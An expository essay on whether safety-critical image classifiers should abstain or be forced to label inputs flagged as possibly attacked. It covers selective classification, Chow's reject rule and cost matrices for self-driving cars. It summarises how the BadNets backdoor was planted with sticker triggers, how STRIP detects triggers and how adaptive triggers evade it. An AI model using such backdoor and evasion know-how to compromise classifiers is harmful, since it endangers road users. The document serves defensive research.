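# Abstention versus forced prediction in safety-critical classifiers

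## Classifiers, flagged inputs and the option of not answering

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as an image of a road sign, to one of a fixed set of labels. A wrong label can do harm when a classifier reads signs for driving software, sorts medical scans or matches faces at secure doors, so designers often add a detector. This is a separate component that judges whether an input is suspicious but doesn't decide its label. An input that the detector marks as suspicious, rightly or wrongly, is called a flagged input.

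Someone must decide in advance what the system does with flagged inputs. Under abstention, also called rejection, the classifier returns no label for them. Under forced prediction, it labels every input, including flagged ones. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) puts the age of the field of abstention at sixty years. Few people object to abstention when a doctor will look at the rejected scans anyway. Cars are harder because a car keeps moving towards a sign even when the classifier returns no label for it, and some researchers conclude that a car's software must always give an answer.

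### Scores, labels and a sticker

Most current image classifiers are neural networks, which produce one score for each label. Usually, a final step called softmax makes the scores positive and makes them add up to 1, and the software then outputs the label with the highest score. For example, a classifier with three labels might give a sign 0.90 for stop, 0.07 for speed limit and 0.03 for warning, in which case it outputs "stop".

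People often treat a classifier's scores as probabilities because they add up to 1. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that other authors dispute this reading. For their own method, it is enough that a sign with a top score of 0.90 is more likely to be classified correctly than one with 0.60, whatever the exact probabilities are.

A high score can also be the work of an attacker. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, took the part of a contractor who trains a network for a customer and plants a backdoor in it, a hidden behaviour that a particular pattern in the input, the trigger, sets off. Their network classified American road signs as stop, speed limit or warning. They pasted a small picture, roughly the size of a Post-it note, onto copies of training images, relabelled the marked stop signs as speed limits, and trained the network on the mixture. With a yellow square, a bomb and a flower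 as triggers, the three resulting networks read between 90.3% and 94.2% of marked stop signs as speed limits. On unmarked signs their average accuracy was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network, so a customer who tested them on ordinary images would have seen little amiss. (The averages do hide something. The network with the bomb trigger recognised 76.3% of speed-limit signs, where the honest one recognised 88.3%.)

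Gu and colleagues then stuck a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the photograph a speed limit with 95% confidence. The stickered sign has since become the standard example in writing on the subject. The simplest safeguard is to refuse any label with a low top score, but a threshold of 0.90 would accept this one. Catching the error requires evidence other than the top score.

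### From a suspicion score to a flag

A detector usually computes a suspicion score for an input and flags the input if the score is over a threshold chosen in advance. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also results in more false flags, which are flags on harmless inputs.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, built a detector for backdoor triggers that makes the procedure easy to follow. When an image arrives, the detector makes many copies of it and blends each copy with a different ordinary picture from a stock that the defender has kept aside. The classifier labels all the blends. If someone blends a handwritten 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the labels scatter, as one would expect. If the 8 carries a trigger and the network has the matching backdoor, the trigger survives the blending and every blend comes out as the attacker's chosen digit, which in their demonstration was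 7. Entropy, a measure of how widely the labels scatter, is therefore very low for a triggered input. When it falls to a set boundary or below, the detector flags the image. (Low values are the suspicious ones here, so the comparison with the threshold runs the other way round.)

Gao and colleagues set the boundary so that the detector would flag 1% of ordinary inputs, and report that it then missed fewer than 1% of triggered ones overall, across handwritten digits, small photographs and German road signs. At that setting, a car that passes 1,000 ordinary signs would get about ten false flags. The 2019 result depends on a trigger that works on any image that carries it. Attackers have since devised triggers that adapt to the image, and *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) lists these among the ways of evading standard checks. A detector that looks for constant behaviour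 would presumably find less of it with such triggers.

Other detectors look for disagreement between models. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the output of a network that locates objects with that of one that outlines them. The experimenters printed a stop sign altered to fool the locating network and drove a test vehicle towards it from 50 metres away. At 25 and 20 metres, the sign fooled the locating network but the outlining network still found it, and this mismatch revealed the attack.

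### Why an input looks suspicious

Two common reasons for flagging an input are that it contains a hidden trigger or that it is an adversarial example. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, at the time of use, so that a normally trained model mislabels it. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) writes the altered input as *x* + *δ*, where *x* is the original and *δ* the change. The classifier's label for *x* + *δ* must differ from its label for *x*, and the size of *δ* must stay below a limit *ε*, which in practice often makes the change too small for people to notice. A change to a physical road sign has to work despite distance, angle and poor light, so it may be quite visible. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terminology from the US National Institute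 of Standards and Technology, describes one such attack that used black and white stickers.

A stop sign with a sticker on it might therefore be either kind of attack. Gu and colleagues distinguish the two in a footnote. An attacker who has planted a backdoor can choose any sticker, because the network learned to react to it during training, while an attacker facing a network without a backdoor has to find a pattern that happens to fool it. The photograph alone may not show which attack occurred, and the methods for repairing the label differ.

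Inputs can also be unusual when there is no attacker. In their glossary, Vassilev and colleagues call an input out-of-distribution if it dates from another time than the model's training data, and perhaps also comes from other surroundings or circumstances. A stop sign half covered in snow would qualify if the training images were all taken in summer. A faded speed-limit sign on which 30 and 80 look alike poses a different problem, because the sign is of a familiar kind but hard to classify. In *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026) describe earlier work on forecasting that distinguishes rejection for novelty, as in the first case, from rejection for ambiguity, as in the second.

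The options for handling a flagged input depend on why it was flagged. A stop sign with a trigger sticker on it still has a correct label, the one it would have received without the sticker. But if a classifier's only labels are stop, speed limit and warning, none of them is correct for a no-entry sign, so the prediction can't be corrected by choosing another label.

### Coverage and selective risk

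Geifman and El-Yaniv use two functions to describe a classifier that may abstain. The first, *f*, is an ordinary classifier, and the second, *g*, returns 1 or 0 for each input. If *g*(*x*) = 1, the pair outputs the label *f*(*x*), and if *g*(*x*) = 0, it outputs "don't know". In the simplest version, *g* compares the top softmax score with a threshold, but *g* can also be a separate detector.

Two numbers describe how such a pair performs. Coverage is the share of inputs that get a label, and selective risk is the error rate among those inputs. In symbols, where E stands for the average over all inputs and *ℓ* is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one:

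coverage = E[*g*(*x*)]

selective risk = E[*ℓ* × *g*(*x*)] / coverage

Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 road signs, rejects 50 and labels the other 950, getting 19 wrong. Its coverage is 950/1,000, or 95%, and its selective risk, which excludes the rejected signs, is 19/950, or 2%. If it had been forced to label the other 50 and got 40 of them wrong, it would have made 59 errors in 1,000, or 5.9%. Abstaining avoids those 40 errors, but it also gives up 10 correct labels and leaves 50 signs unlabelled. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm an error does and how much harm a missing label does, and neither coverage nor selective risk measures harm.

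The 50 rejections in this example could also have been better chosen. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real systems with a hypothetical one that ranks inputs perfectly and so rejects every wrong label before any right one. That system would have rejected 50 of the 59 errors, leaving nine among 950 labels, for a selective risk of just under 1%. The gap between real and perfect ranking comes partly from inputs that nobody could classify with certainty and partly from scores that put inputs in the wrong order. Calibration, a popular remedy, rescales the scores to match observed frequencies, but Rabanser and Papernot find that its usual form rarely changes the order and so does little for abstention.

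*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two versions of the problem. Designers can limit selective risk and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise selective risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv took the first approach. Their classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, was 93.54% accurate when it labelled every image. With the error rate limited to 5%, it could still label 96% of the test images. Coverage fell to 85% with a 2% limit and 79% with a 1% limit.

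Their method guarantees the ceiling with high probability, assuming that future inputs come from the same source as the ones used to set the threshold. Someone who puts stickers on signs breaks that assumption. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, shows that an adversary can also manipulate the signals a classifier uses to decide when to abstain, either to hide errors or to deny service, while the model's accuracy stays high.

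### What can follow a flag

The system can discard a flagged input and carry on as though it had never arrived. It can also pass control to a fallback, which is whatever the whole system does when a component gives no usable answer. For example, Geifman and El-Yaniv imagine a driving network that disengages in good time and alerts the human driver. Finally, a component called the corrector can attempt label recovery, which means estimating the label the input would have had without the attack.

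Morimoto and colleagues, who build correctors, grant that rejecting inputs may be enough for many tasks. A face-recognition lock can discard a suspicious image and stay shut, and the visitor can try again. Ahlers and colleagues call defences that discard flagged inputs firewalls, and argue that a car cannot discard its image of a stickered sign in this way. They judge a corrector by its poisoned accuracy, the share of trigger-carrying inputs that receive their true label. A firewall that caught every trigger would score zero on this measure because it gives those inputs no label, even if the car using it stopped safely every time.

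That oddity comes from drawing conclusions about the whole vehicle from one component's output, the classifier's label or abstention. The vehicle keeps moving whether that output is "stop", "speed limit" or nothing, and at 50 km/h it covers about 14 metres every second. What it does over that distance depends on the software that turns labels into braking and steering.

*AdROD* (2026) tests this link in simulation. A car approaches a stop sign with an adversarial patch on it, and each run ends in a safe stop before the line, a marginal stop on or slightly past it, or a missed stop, in which the vehicle never confirms the sign and skips the braking procedure. In this set-up, the car drives on when the label is missing, just as it would if there were no sign.

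A correct label can also arrive too late to help. One version of the *AdROD* defence tracks the sign from frame to frame and treats it as attacked only after it has been missing for a set number of frames. At 20 to 35 km/h, this version left slightly larger margins before the line. At higher speeds, the wait used up braking distance, and the camera caught too few frames of the sign for tracking to start. If the wait were ten frames and the camera took thirty frames a second, a car at 50 km/h would travel 4.6 metres before the defence acted.

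## The argument that a flagged input must still receive a label

Researchers who built detectors did not always want a label for the flagged input. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) describes a small network that detects adversarial examples alongside a classifier. Because the detector doesn't directly reveal the correct label, the paper proposes a fallback, such as asking a person to check. *MagNet* (2017) combines a detector with a repair step. The detector rejects images that are very unlike ordinary ones, and the repair step replaces a less unusual image with a similar, more ordinary version, which then goes to the classifier. Whether an image gets a label depends on how unusual it is, regardless of what the label is for.

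Some researchers favoured abstention. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest for classifiers that could tell birds from bicycles without ever making a confident mistake. Classifiers could abstain on every adversarial image, but the organisers required 80% accuracy on a private set of ordinary images to stop entrants from abstaining on everything. *A Research Agenda* (2019), which concerns defences that change their behaviour over time, also says abstention is likely to be important in many practical settings.

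Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, apply this view to self-driving cars. They suggest that a car uncertain about an object could steer around it, brake smoothly to a halt or hand control to a person. They consider all three much better than a wrong answer, and none requires the car to identify the object.

In the same year, Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019) argued the opposite in *Februus*. Their system cuts the suspected trigger out of an image and fills in the gap before the classifier sees it. They intended it for "time-bound" systems, in which detecting a trigger and discarding the input is "often not an option". They support this with the example of a stop sign with a sticker on it, where a self-driving car "must make a timely and safe decision". They tested Februus on images and did not test what a car would do without a label.

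Two other groups reached similar conclusions while working on different attacks. In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) defended classifiers against printed patches. An earlier defence could only raise an alarm, so an attacker could force it to abstain every time. Xiang and colleagues object that this can compromise applications with no human fallback, such as fully automated vehicles without drivers. Their claim is narrower than that of Doan and colleagues because it allows abstention wherever a competent person can take over.

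*Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2022) is about drones and small ground vehicles whose sensors receive false signals, such as fake GPS. They argue that detecting the attack isn't enough, because the drone may crash after the alarm. Many drones can land automatically when something fails, but an attacked drone might come down in a dangerous place or in the attackers' hands. Their system, DeLorean, therefore keeps the vehicle under control by reconstructing its position and motion. This supports the need to keep acting after an input is flagged, but DeLorean doesn't recover a label, so the work doesn't show that the action requires a classification.

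Morimoto and colleagues gave the fullest statement of this argument as it applies to cars in January 2026. They consider a car that detects an attack on a road sign. If the car ignores the sign and drives on, it will fail to stop if the sign was a stop sign. If it stops whenever it detects an attack, it may stop where it shouldn't, because the sign might have been a speed limit. They conclude that the car has to work out what the sign was.

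Ahlers and colleagues followed in February 2026 with *Kill it with FIRE*, which makes the claim more strongly in some places than in others. In their review of earlier work, they write that abstention "is infeasible" in settings like autonomous driving. In their threat model, which sets out what the attacker and defender can do, they write that it "may be infeasible" in safety-critical settings. They then assume that the system can't discard flagged inputs and must produce a prediction for every query. This is a reasonable way to define a research problem, but it isn't evidence that cars face that problem.

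The disagreement over whether a flagged input needs a label also affects how researchers score their systems. Laidlaw and Feizi count an abstention as an error if the image is unaltered, but not if it is adversarial, whereas an abstention never earns credit under poisoned accuracy. Using either measure to compare a detector with a corrector therefore means taking a side in the disagreement.

### The steps of the argument

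Put together, the statements from *Februus* to *Kill it with FIRE* amount to this:

1. The world does not pause when the classifier returns no label.
2. A missing label therefore leads to some default action, even if that action is just to carry on.
3. No default action is safe for every label the input might have had.
4. No other source can supply the label in time.
5. Therefore, the system must recover the label from the flagged input.

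Morimoto and colleagues defend the claim that no default is safe, and Dash and colleagues defend a version of it for drones. Xiang and colleagues state part of the fourth premise as a condition when they limit their objection to systems without a human fallback. Otherwise, the papers mostly rely on the example of the stickered sign, in which one classifier classifies a single image and no other part of the car has any information about the road.

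The first premise, that time is limited, is obviously true of a moving car, but it only requires a decision before a deadline, which is a much weaker requirement than a label for every query. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h can first read a stop sign from 50 metres away. Braking fairly gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 32 metres to stop, which leaves 18 metres, or 1.3 seconds, to decide. A camera that takes 30 frames a second will capture about 38 images of the sign in that time, so the car could discard several of them and still stop in time.

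The deadline does rule out slow repairs, as Ahlers and colleagues say. ZIP, the earlier corrector they compare with their own, took about 1.4 seconds or more per image on a powerful graphics processor. In that time, the car in the example above would have passed the point where it had to start braking.

The second premise, that the system must always act, is hard to dispute because continuing at the same speed is also an action. But the premise doesn't determine which action follows, and engineers can choose that. The simulated car in *AdROD* drove past the attacked sign because its software treated a missing label like a missing sign, but different software could have slowed the car down.

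Morimoto and colleagues describe a dilemma between two defaults, driving on and stopping, and show that neither is safe for both a stop sign and a speed limit. They don't consider a car that slows down, checks for other traffic and prepares to stop.

*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) provides some evidence about such intermediate actions from an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi. In one design, a flag from the detector triggered a fallback that could control the aircraft's speed. The camera-based controller resumed control when the images looked safe, and the aircraft could stop completely if the flags continued. This reduced system failures by 42% without correcting any images, but more than half of the failures remained. Stopping may also be riskier for a car, which is much more likely to have another vehicle close behind it.

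Taken strictly, the third premise is probably true, because any default will be wrong for some sign on some road. But correctors can't meet that standard either. On ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, Xiang and colleagues could mathematically guarantee that PatchCleanser would return the correct label for only 62.1% of images against a patch covering 2% of the picture. A corrector can also succeed at its task and still return a wrong label. *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors* (2020) defines recovery as finding the prediction closest to the one the classifier made before the attack, and that prediction might have been wrong. If an imperfect corrector is acceptable, an imperfect default can't be ruled out just because it sometimes fails. The two should be compared by how often each fails and how much harm results.

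A better argument against relying on a default is that an attacker can trigger it on purpose. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) describes a self-driving car that asks the driver to take over whenever it can't read a sign reliably. Someone who can make signs unreadable to the software can switch off self-driving in every car that passes. Handovers at every junction would be intolerable, even if one a month is harmless. Xiang and colleagues also raise this problem. It remains even if each handover is safe, so it supports label recovery in cases where the dilemma about stop signs and speed limits doesn't.

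The fourth premise is the weakest, because a car usually has more information than one image. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020), which draws on an investigation of deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users, reports that physical adversarial examples were unstable on video. An altered object would fool the network in some frames but not in others. The paper recommends treating this inconsistency as a possible sign of attack, but the inconsistency also means that some of the 38 photographs in the earlier example might receive the correct label without any repair.

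The experiments with DeLorean show how useful the sensors that are not under attack can be. Dash and colleagues first attacked two of a drone's five sensors, GPS and the accelerometer, while the drone used an older recovery method. That method ignores all the sensors once it detects an attack. The drone rose to 18 metres instead of 10 during take-off and later landed 15 metres from its destination. DeLorean identifies the sensors under attack and keeps using the others, and it recovered the vehicles in 93% of cases. In another design for the taxiing aircraft, the controller took position and heading from GPS instead whenever the detector flagged the camera image.

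These results don't fully carry over to road signs. GPS gives a car's position but not the meaning of a sign. A stored map might supply the meaning, but it won't include a temporary sign that a road crew put up this morning. The flickering that Evtimov and colleagues saw involved adversarial examples. A network with a backdoor has learned to react to its trigger, so a yellow sticker may well work in nearly every frame where it is visible, and the other frames would then repeat the error. Tests of a classifier on its own can't show whether another source can supply the label in time, because that depends on the vehicle's equipment and the kind of attack.

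### A safe action instead of a label

The strongest objection to the argument is that a vehicle needs a safe action, and a label is only one way to find it. Doan and colleagues ask for a "timely and safe decision" and then for a label, without explaining why the decision requires one.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, set out the basis of this objection a year before *Februus*. They note that stop signs blow over in the wind, that they are missing from some junctions that should have them, and that pedestrians wear T-shirts printed with road signs. Even the best software misreads some ordinary signs, and a perfect classifier would still not help where the sign was missing. Designers of self-driving cars must therefore build control systems that safely handle errors in stop-sign detection, whether or not anyone attacks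 the sign.

Attackers have easier options than a carefully designed sticker. They can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and, as Gilmer and colleagues point out, would fool the software every time. No corrector can recover a label from a sign that is covered or missing. If a car can cross the junction safely without that label, it can presumably also do so when the sign is standing but flagged. If it can't, a corrector solves only a small part of the problem.

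For some flagged inputs, any label would be wrong. Evtimov and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers projected false stop signs, pedestrians and lane markers onto and around a road, causing an autonomous vehicle to stop or leave its lane. They argue that a car's vision software shouldn't treat painted, printed or projected signs as real, and that a system should stop processing such inputs or ignore them. A corrector that must label every flagged input would have to choose a type of sign for a projection, even though no sign was there.

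Evtimov and colleagues report, however, that for many uses there is no simple rule for identifying a safe response to an invalid input. This is a real difficulty for the objection, because someone has to specify what a car can safely do at a particular junction, in traffic, with about a second to respond.

Supporters of label recovery can also reply that signs differ from most other things a car sees. Laidlaw and Feizi's advice to avoid an uncertain object works well for a fallen branch, since a car can steer around it without knowing what it is. A stop sign is already out of the way, beside the road, and matters because of its instruction, which may not be visible anywhere else. Two junctions can have the same width, layout and traffic, yet a car must stop at one and has priority at the other. Drivers on the crossing road act on the same rule, so a car that doesn't know it may misjudge what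 they will do. Traffic lights give nearly all of their instruction through colour.

How well this reply works depends on the sign. A car that can't read a stop sign at a junction can creep forward and look both ways, as a careful driver does when the traffic lights fail, though this takes longer. An unreadable speed-limit sign is often less urgent still, because the car can keep to a cautious speed until the next one. But the car needs the label for a no-entry sign, because driving the wrong way up a one-way street is dangerous even at low speed.

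The objection therefore refutes the claim that a flagged input must receive a label. Road signs sometimes fall over, so a car that can't cope without a label isn't ready for the road. Recovering the label may still be useful, because a car that correctly reads a flagged sign as "no entry" is better off than one that has to guess. But establishing the benefit over having no label requires measuring both the corrector's errors and the harm caused by the car's behaviour without a label. Ahlers and colleagues, for instance, measured their corrector's accuracy on 21 combinations of network, image collection and attack, but they illustrated the harm only with the example of a car that meets a sign with stickers on it.

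### Where rejection is affordable

In other settings, the simplest being access control, few people would insist on a label. A phone that unlocks by face recognition, such as the iPhone X that Gilmer and colleagues mention, can stay locked when the match is uncertain, and its owner can type a passcode. At a staffed entrance, a guard can compare the person's face with the picture on file. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* likewise suggests that a face-recognition system used to verify identity could request human help when it detects a possible attack. The main consequence is a short delay for a legitimate visitor.

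However, whether abstaining is safe depends on what the system does by default. Gilmer and colleagues also describe cameras that look for people banned from an area and let everyone else walk in. These cameras use the same technology as the phone, but if the classifier abstains on a banned person's disguised face, that person gets in, just as they would with a wrong label, unless the abstention also alerts a guard.

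Malware scanning allows more time. An app store can hold back a suspicious program until a specialist has examined it, and the main harm is a delay for the developer. Gilmer and colleagues note that companies often deploy statistical malware detectors assuming that a motivated attacker can fool them, and that one use for these detectors is to send malicious programs to the right experts. This only works if there are enough experts. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* describes an attacker who disables this fallback by submitting more programs that require manual review than the reviewers can handle. New apps and updates are then stuck in the queue, even though each rejection is harmless on its own.

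In medicine, Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that when a diagnostic model flags a possible attack, it could return no diagnosis and indicate that further tests are needed. In retinal screening, for example, if a photograph of the back of the eye is too poor for the software to grade, the clinic can take another picture or refer the patient to an eye doctor. The disease usually develops over months or years, so a wait of a few days rarely matters. The doctor can also do the same job as the software, which isn't true of every fallback. Referrals cost money, though, and a clinic that referred half its patients would gain little from the software.

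Three conditions make rejection practical in these cases. There is time to wait for another answer, whether a few seconds to type a passcode or days until a medical appointment. There is a competent fallback with enough capacity to handle the rejected inputs. The default in the meantime is nearly harmless, because the phone stays locked, the app stays out of the store, and nobody starts or rules out treatment based on a bad photograph.

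A car travelling at 50 km/h has about a second to act, a human driver may not be paying attention or may not be there at all, and both braking and carrying on can cause a collision. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) notes that, for vehicles and other machines that steer by camera, coming to a complete stop sacrifices performance for safety, and falling back on a human operator is expensive to organise.

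Some driving doesn't meet these conditions, and some uses outside driving do. A car moving through an empty car park at walking pace can stop almost at once and is unlikely to be hit, so rejecting a suspicious sign may do no more harm than rejecting an input on a phone. A hospital that uses software to read the brain scan of a patient with a suspected stroke has only minutes, and if no specialist is on duty, an abstention may leave the patient without timely treatment. The case for forcing a label is therefore stronger in the hospital than in the car park.

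## Calculating when refusing to answer costs more than guessing

A classifier should give a label for the stroke patient but refuse in the car park because the costs of the possible outcomes differ. Engineers were already weighing such costs in the 1950s. Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters, for example on cheques, by assigning a cost to each outcome in advance and finding the procedure with the lowest average cost. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), describes the best rule for rejecting inputs, which researchers now call Chow's rule.

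### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong label costs 1, a right label costs nothing and a rejection costs *c*, whatever the true label is. If the most likely label has probability *p*, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so answering costs 1 − *p* on average. Answering is at least as cheap as rejecting when

1 − *p* ≤ *c*, or equivalently *p* ≥ 1 − *c*.

The total cost is the sum of the costs for individual inputs, so choosing the lower-cost option for each input minimizes the total. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs *c* = 0.2, the classifier should answer when its top probability is at least 0.8. It should label a sign that has a 0.85 probability of being a stop sign, because guessing has an expected cost of 0.15. At a probability of 0.7, guessing has an expected cost of 0.3, so it should reject the input. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020)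 points out that if the probability is above 0.8, the classifier doesn't need to determine whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

If the penalty for rejecting, *c*, is high enough, the classifier should always answer. With *K* labels, the probabilities add up to 1, so the largest is at least 1/*K*. If an error has a penalty of 1, the best guess has an expected penalty of at most 1 − 1/*K*. Chow's rule therefore recommends forced prediction whenever *c* is above that limit, which is 0.5 for two labels, about 0.67 for three and 0.975 for forty. With three labels, a rejection only has to be just over two-thirds as bad as an error. *Kill it with FIRE* claims that abstention is infeasible in autonomous driving. In these terms, that means *c* is higher than the expected penalty of the best guess for every flagged sign. A test of image classifiers can't settle whether this is true, because it depends on cars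 and roads.

Many designers never choose a value for *c*, which is hard to do when errors and rejections are measured in different units, such as injuries and minutes of delay. They set a maximum error rate or a minimum coverage instead. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that all three approaches lead to the same kind of procedure. The classifier picks the label with the lowest expected cost and rejects the input if that cost is over a threshold. (Inputs exactly on the threshold may need a random choice.) If a designer asks for 95% coverage and this puts the threshold on the top probability at 0.90, the designer has in effect treated a rejection as a tenth as bad as an error.

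### When one error is worse than another

Chow's simple rule treats all errors alike, but missing a stop sign is usually much worse than stopping unnecessarily. The more general method uses a cost matrix, which lists the loss from each action under each possible true label, and weights those losses by the labels' probabilities. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) stresses that the action with the lowest expected loss may be the one that suits the less likely label. For instance, a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

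The costs in the following table are invented. A car in a town approaches a sign that is either a stop sign or a speed limit sign. The car's fallback costs 15 in either case.

| Action | Cost if stop sign | Cost if speed limit | Expected cost at P(stop) = 0.55 | Expected cost at P(stop) = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat as stop | 0 | 10 | 4.5 | 8 |
| Treat as speed limit | 100 | 0 | 55 | 20 |
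| Fallback | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

When P(stop) is 0.55, the classifier is barely better than a coin toss, but the car should clearly stop, with an expected loss of 0.45 × 10 = 4.5. At 0.2, the sign is four times as likely to be a speed limit as a stop sign, but stopping still has the lowest expected loss. Driving on becomes the better choice only when P(stop) falls below about 0.09.

The fallback is never the best choice here at any probability, because it costs more than even a needless stop. Elkan gives the general rule that there is no reason to take an action if it costs at least as much as another, whatever the true class is. A designer with these costs would be right to force a prediction, even with an inaccurate classifier.

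A needless stop on a motorway could cause a pile-up, so suppose it costs 60 and the other costs stay the same. At a probability of 0.55, treating the sign as a stop now has an expected cost of 0.45 × 60 = 27, compared with 55 for driving on and 15 for the fallback. The fallback has the lowest expected cost at every probability between 0.15 and 0.75. The image and the classifier are the same as in town, and only the cost of a needless stop has changed.

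A fallback is worth having only if it costs less than *MN*/(*M* + *N*), where *M* is the cost of a missed stop and *N* the cost of a needless one. Both guesses have this expected cost when P(stop) is *N*/(*M* + *N*), and at any other probability the better guess costs less. The limit is about 9.1 in the town and 37.5 on the motorway. If both errors cost 1, it is 0.5, which is Chow's limit for two labels.

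Real fallbacks don't have a single cost either. A car that slows to walking pace does little harm at a speed-limit sign, but at a stop sign it may still roll into the path of another car. If those outcomes cost 5 and 25, the fallback costs 16 on average at P(stop) = 0.55. That is still less than the 27 for stopping on the motorway, but the fallback's cost now depends on the same doubtful probability as the costs of guessing.

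Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. In the cost matrix for a well-known German credit dataset, refusing a loan costs 0 if the customer would have defaulted and 1 if the customer would have repaid. The bank keeps its money in both cases, so Elkan argues that the two costs must be equal. The same mistake is easy to make with self-driving cars. If the fallback is to brake to a halt in the lane, the car does exactly what it would do at a stop sign, so the two actions should have the same costs even if one is called abstention.

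### Speed, traffic and time left

The harm from abstaining also changes from moment to moment. The car in the earlier example travels at 50 km/h, first reads the sign from 50 metres away and needs 32 metres to stop gently. If it rejects the first image, it travels 46 centimetres in the thirtieth of a second before the next one arrives, which has almost no effect. Once the car is within 32 metres, each rejection means it must brake harder later. Stopping from 20 metres away takes a deceleration of 4.8 metres per second squared, and from 12 metres it takes 8, which is about as much as tyres can manage on a dry road.

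Speed has a large effect because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. At 30 km/h, the same gentle braking takes about 12 metres, which leaves more than four seconds for rejecting images. At 100 km/h it takes about 129 metres, so a car that first reads the sign at 50 metres is already too late to stop gently and has no time to reject any images. A lorry close behind makes a needless stop more dangerous, as well as any fallback that involves braking.

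Elkan allows costs to differ from one case to the next, so a designer can apply Chow's rule to each image with a value of *c* that rises as the car approaches. With invented values again, *c* might be 0.05 at 50 metres, so the classifier would answer only if the top probability was at least 0.95. At 35 metres *c* might be 0.4, and a probability of 0.6 would be enough. Closer still, *c* passes 0.67, and a classifier with three labels must answer. On this account, forced prediction is right only for the last part of an approach. Strictly, *c* should include the expected cost of everything that follows, such as the chance that the next image is no clearer.

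### When the probabilities are wrong

All these calculations assume the probabilities are correct. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, give an example in which they are only estimates. The classifier overestimates the probability of one class and underestimates that of the other where the two overlap, so it accepts some inputs of the first class that it should reject and rejects some of the second that it should accept. Raising the threshold fixes one problem but makes the other worse, so no single threshold gives the best result.

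Their remedy is a separate threshold for each class. They tested it on 10,944 points from aerial and radar images of farmland in England, with five classes such as potatoes and bare soil. At rejection rates up to 20%, it gave better accuracy than a single threshold. However, they chose the thresholds on the same test data they used to measure accuracy, which favours the method with more thresholds to adjust. The remedy also works only on errors that follow a stable pattern, whereas an attacker can make the error as large as the attack allows and aim it at one sign.

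Small errors in a probability are often harmless. In the town example, the car stops for every estimate above 0.09, so a car that puts P(stop) at 0.2 when it is really 0.55 still does the right thing. A small error near a threshold can change the action, but it does little harm because the two actions have nearly the same expected loss there. On the motorway, for instance, stopping has an expected loss of 15.6 at P(stop) = 0.74, against 15 for the fallback.

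An attack causes the other kind of error, which moves the estimate from one end of the range to the other. The network in *BadNets* classified a stop sign bearing a yellow Post-it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. If the car treats that confidence as a probability, P(stop) is at most 0.05. The expected cost of driving on is then at most 5, which is less than the cost of the fallback (15) or of a needless stop, in town or on the motorway. The true cost is 100, because the sign is a stop sign. Adjusting the costs is a poor fix, because the car would choose the fallback only if it cost less than 5, and would then also fall back at many ordinary signs.

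The designers might not notice, either. Chow showed that they can calculate the error rate from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. Inputs newly rejected when the threshold rises from 0.90 to 0.91 have an error probability between 9% and 10%, and adding up the expected errors from each such step gives the total without checking any labels. But the result is accurate only if the probabilities are, and this method would count each stickered stop sign as one-twentieth of an error.

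Attackers can also make a model too uncertain, as Rabanser shows with *Mirage*, a method that artificially raises a model's uncertainty about chosen inputs. A system that follows Chow's rule would then reject inputs it could have labelled correctly. The proposed defence includes an audit that compares the model's confidence with how often it is right. The audit requires test inputs of the affected kind, which nobody has for an attack they haven't seen.

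### Finding a probability for a flagged input

A flag is useful here because it is a reason to stop trusting the classifier's score. But the calculation still needs a probability, which has to come from another source.

One source is the record of what flagged signs have turned out to be. Suppose that the classifier gives a flagged sign a 5% probability of being a stop sign, that half of all such flags are false, and that 60% of the signs people attack are stop signs. (These numbers are invented too.) If the flag is false, the 5% stands. If it is real, the score means nothing and the best estimate is 60%. The combined probability is

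0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.325.

In town, the car should now stop, because stopping has an expected loss of 6.75, compared with 32.5 for driving on. On the motorway, it should use the fallback, which has an expected loss of 15, compared with 32.5 for driving on and 40.5 for stopping. Taking the score at face value would have sent the car past the sign in both places.

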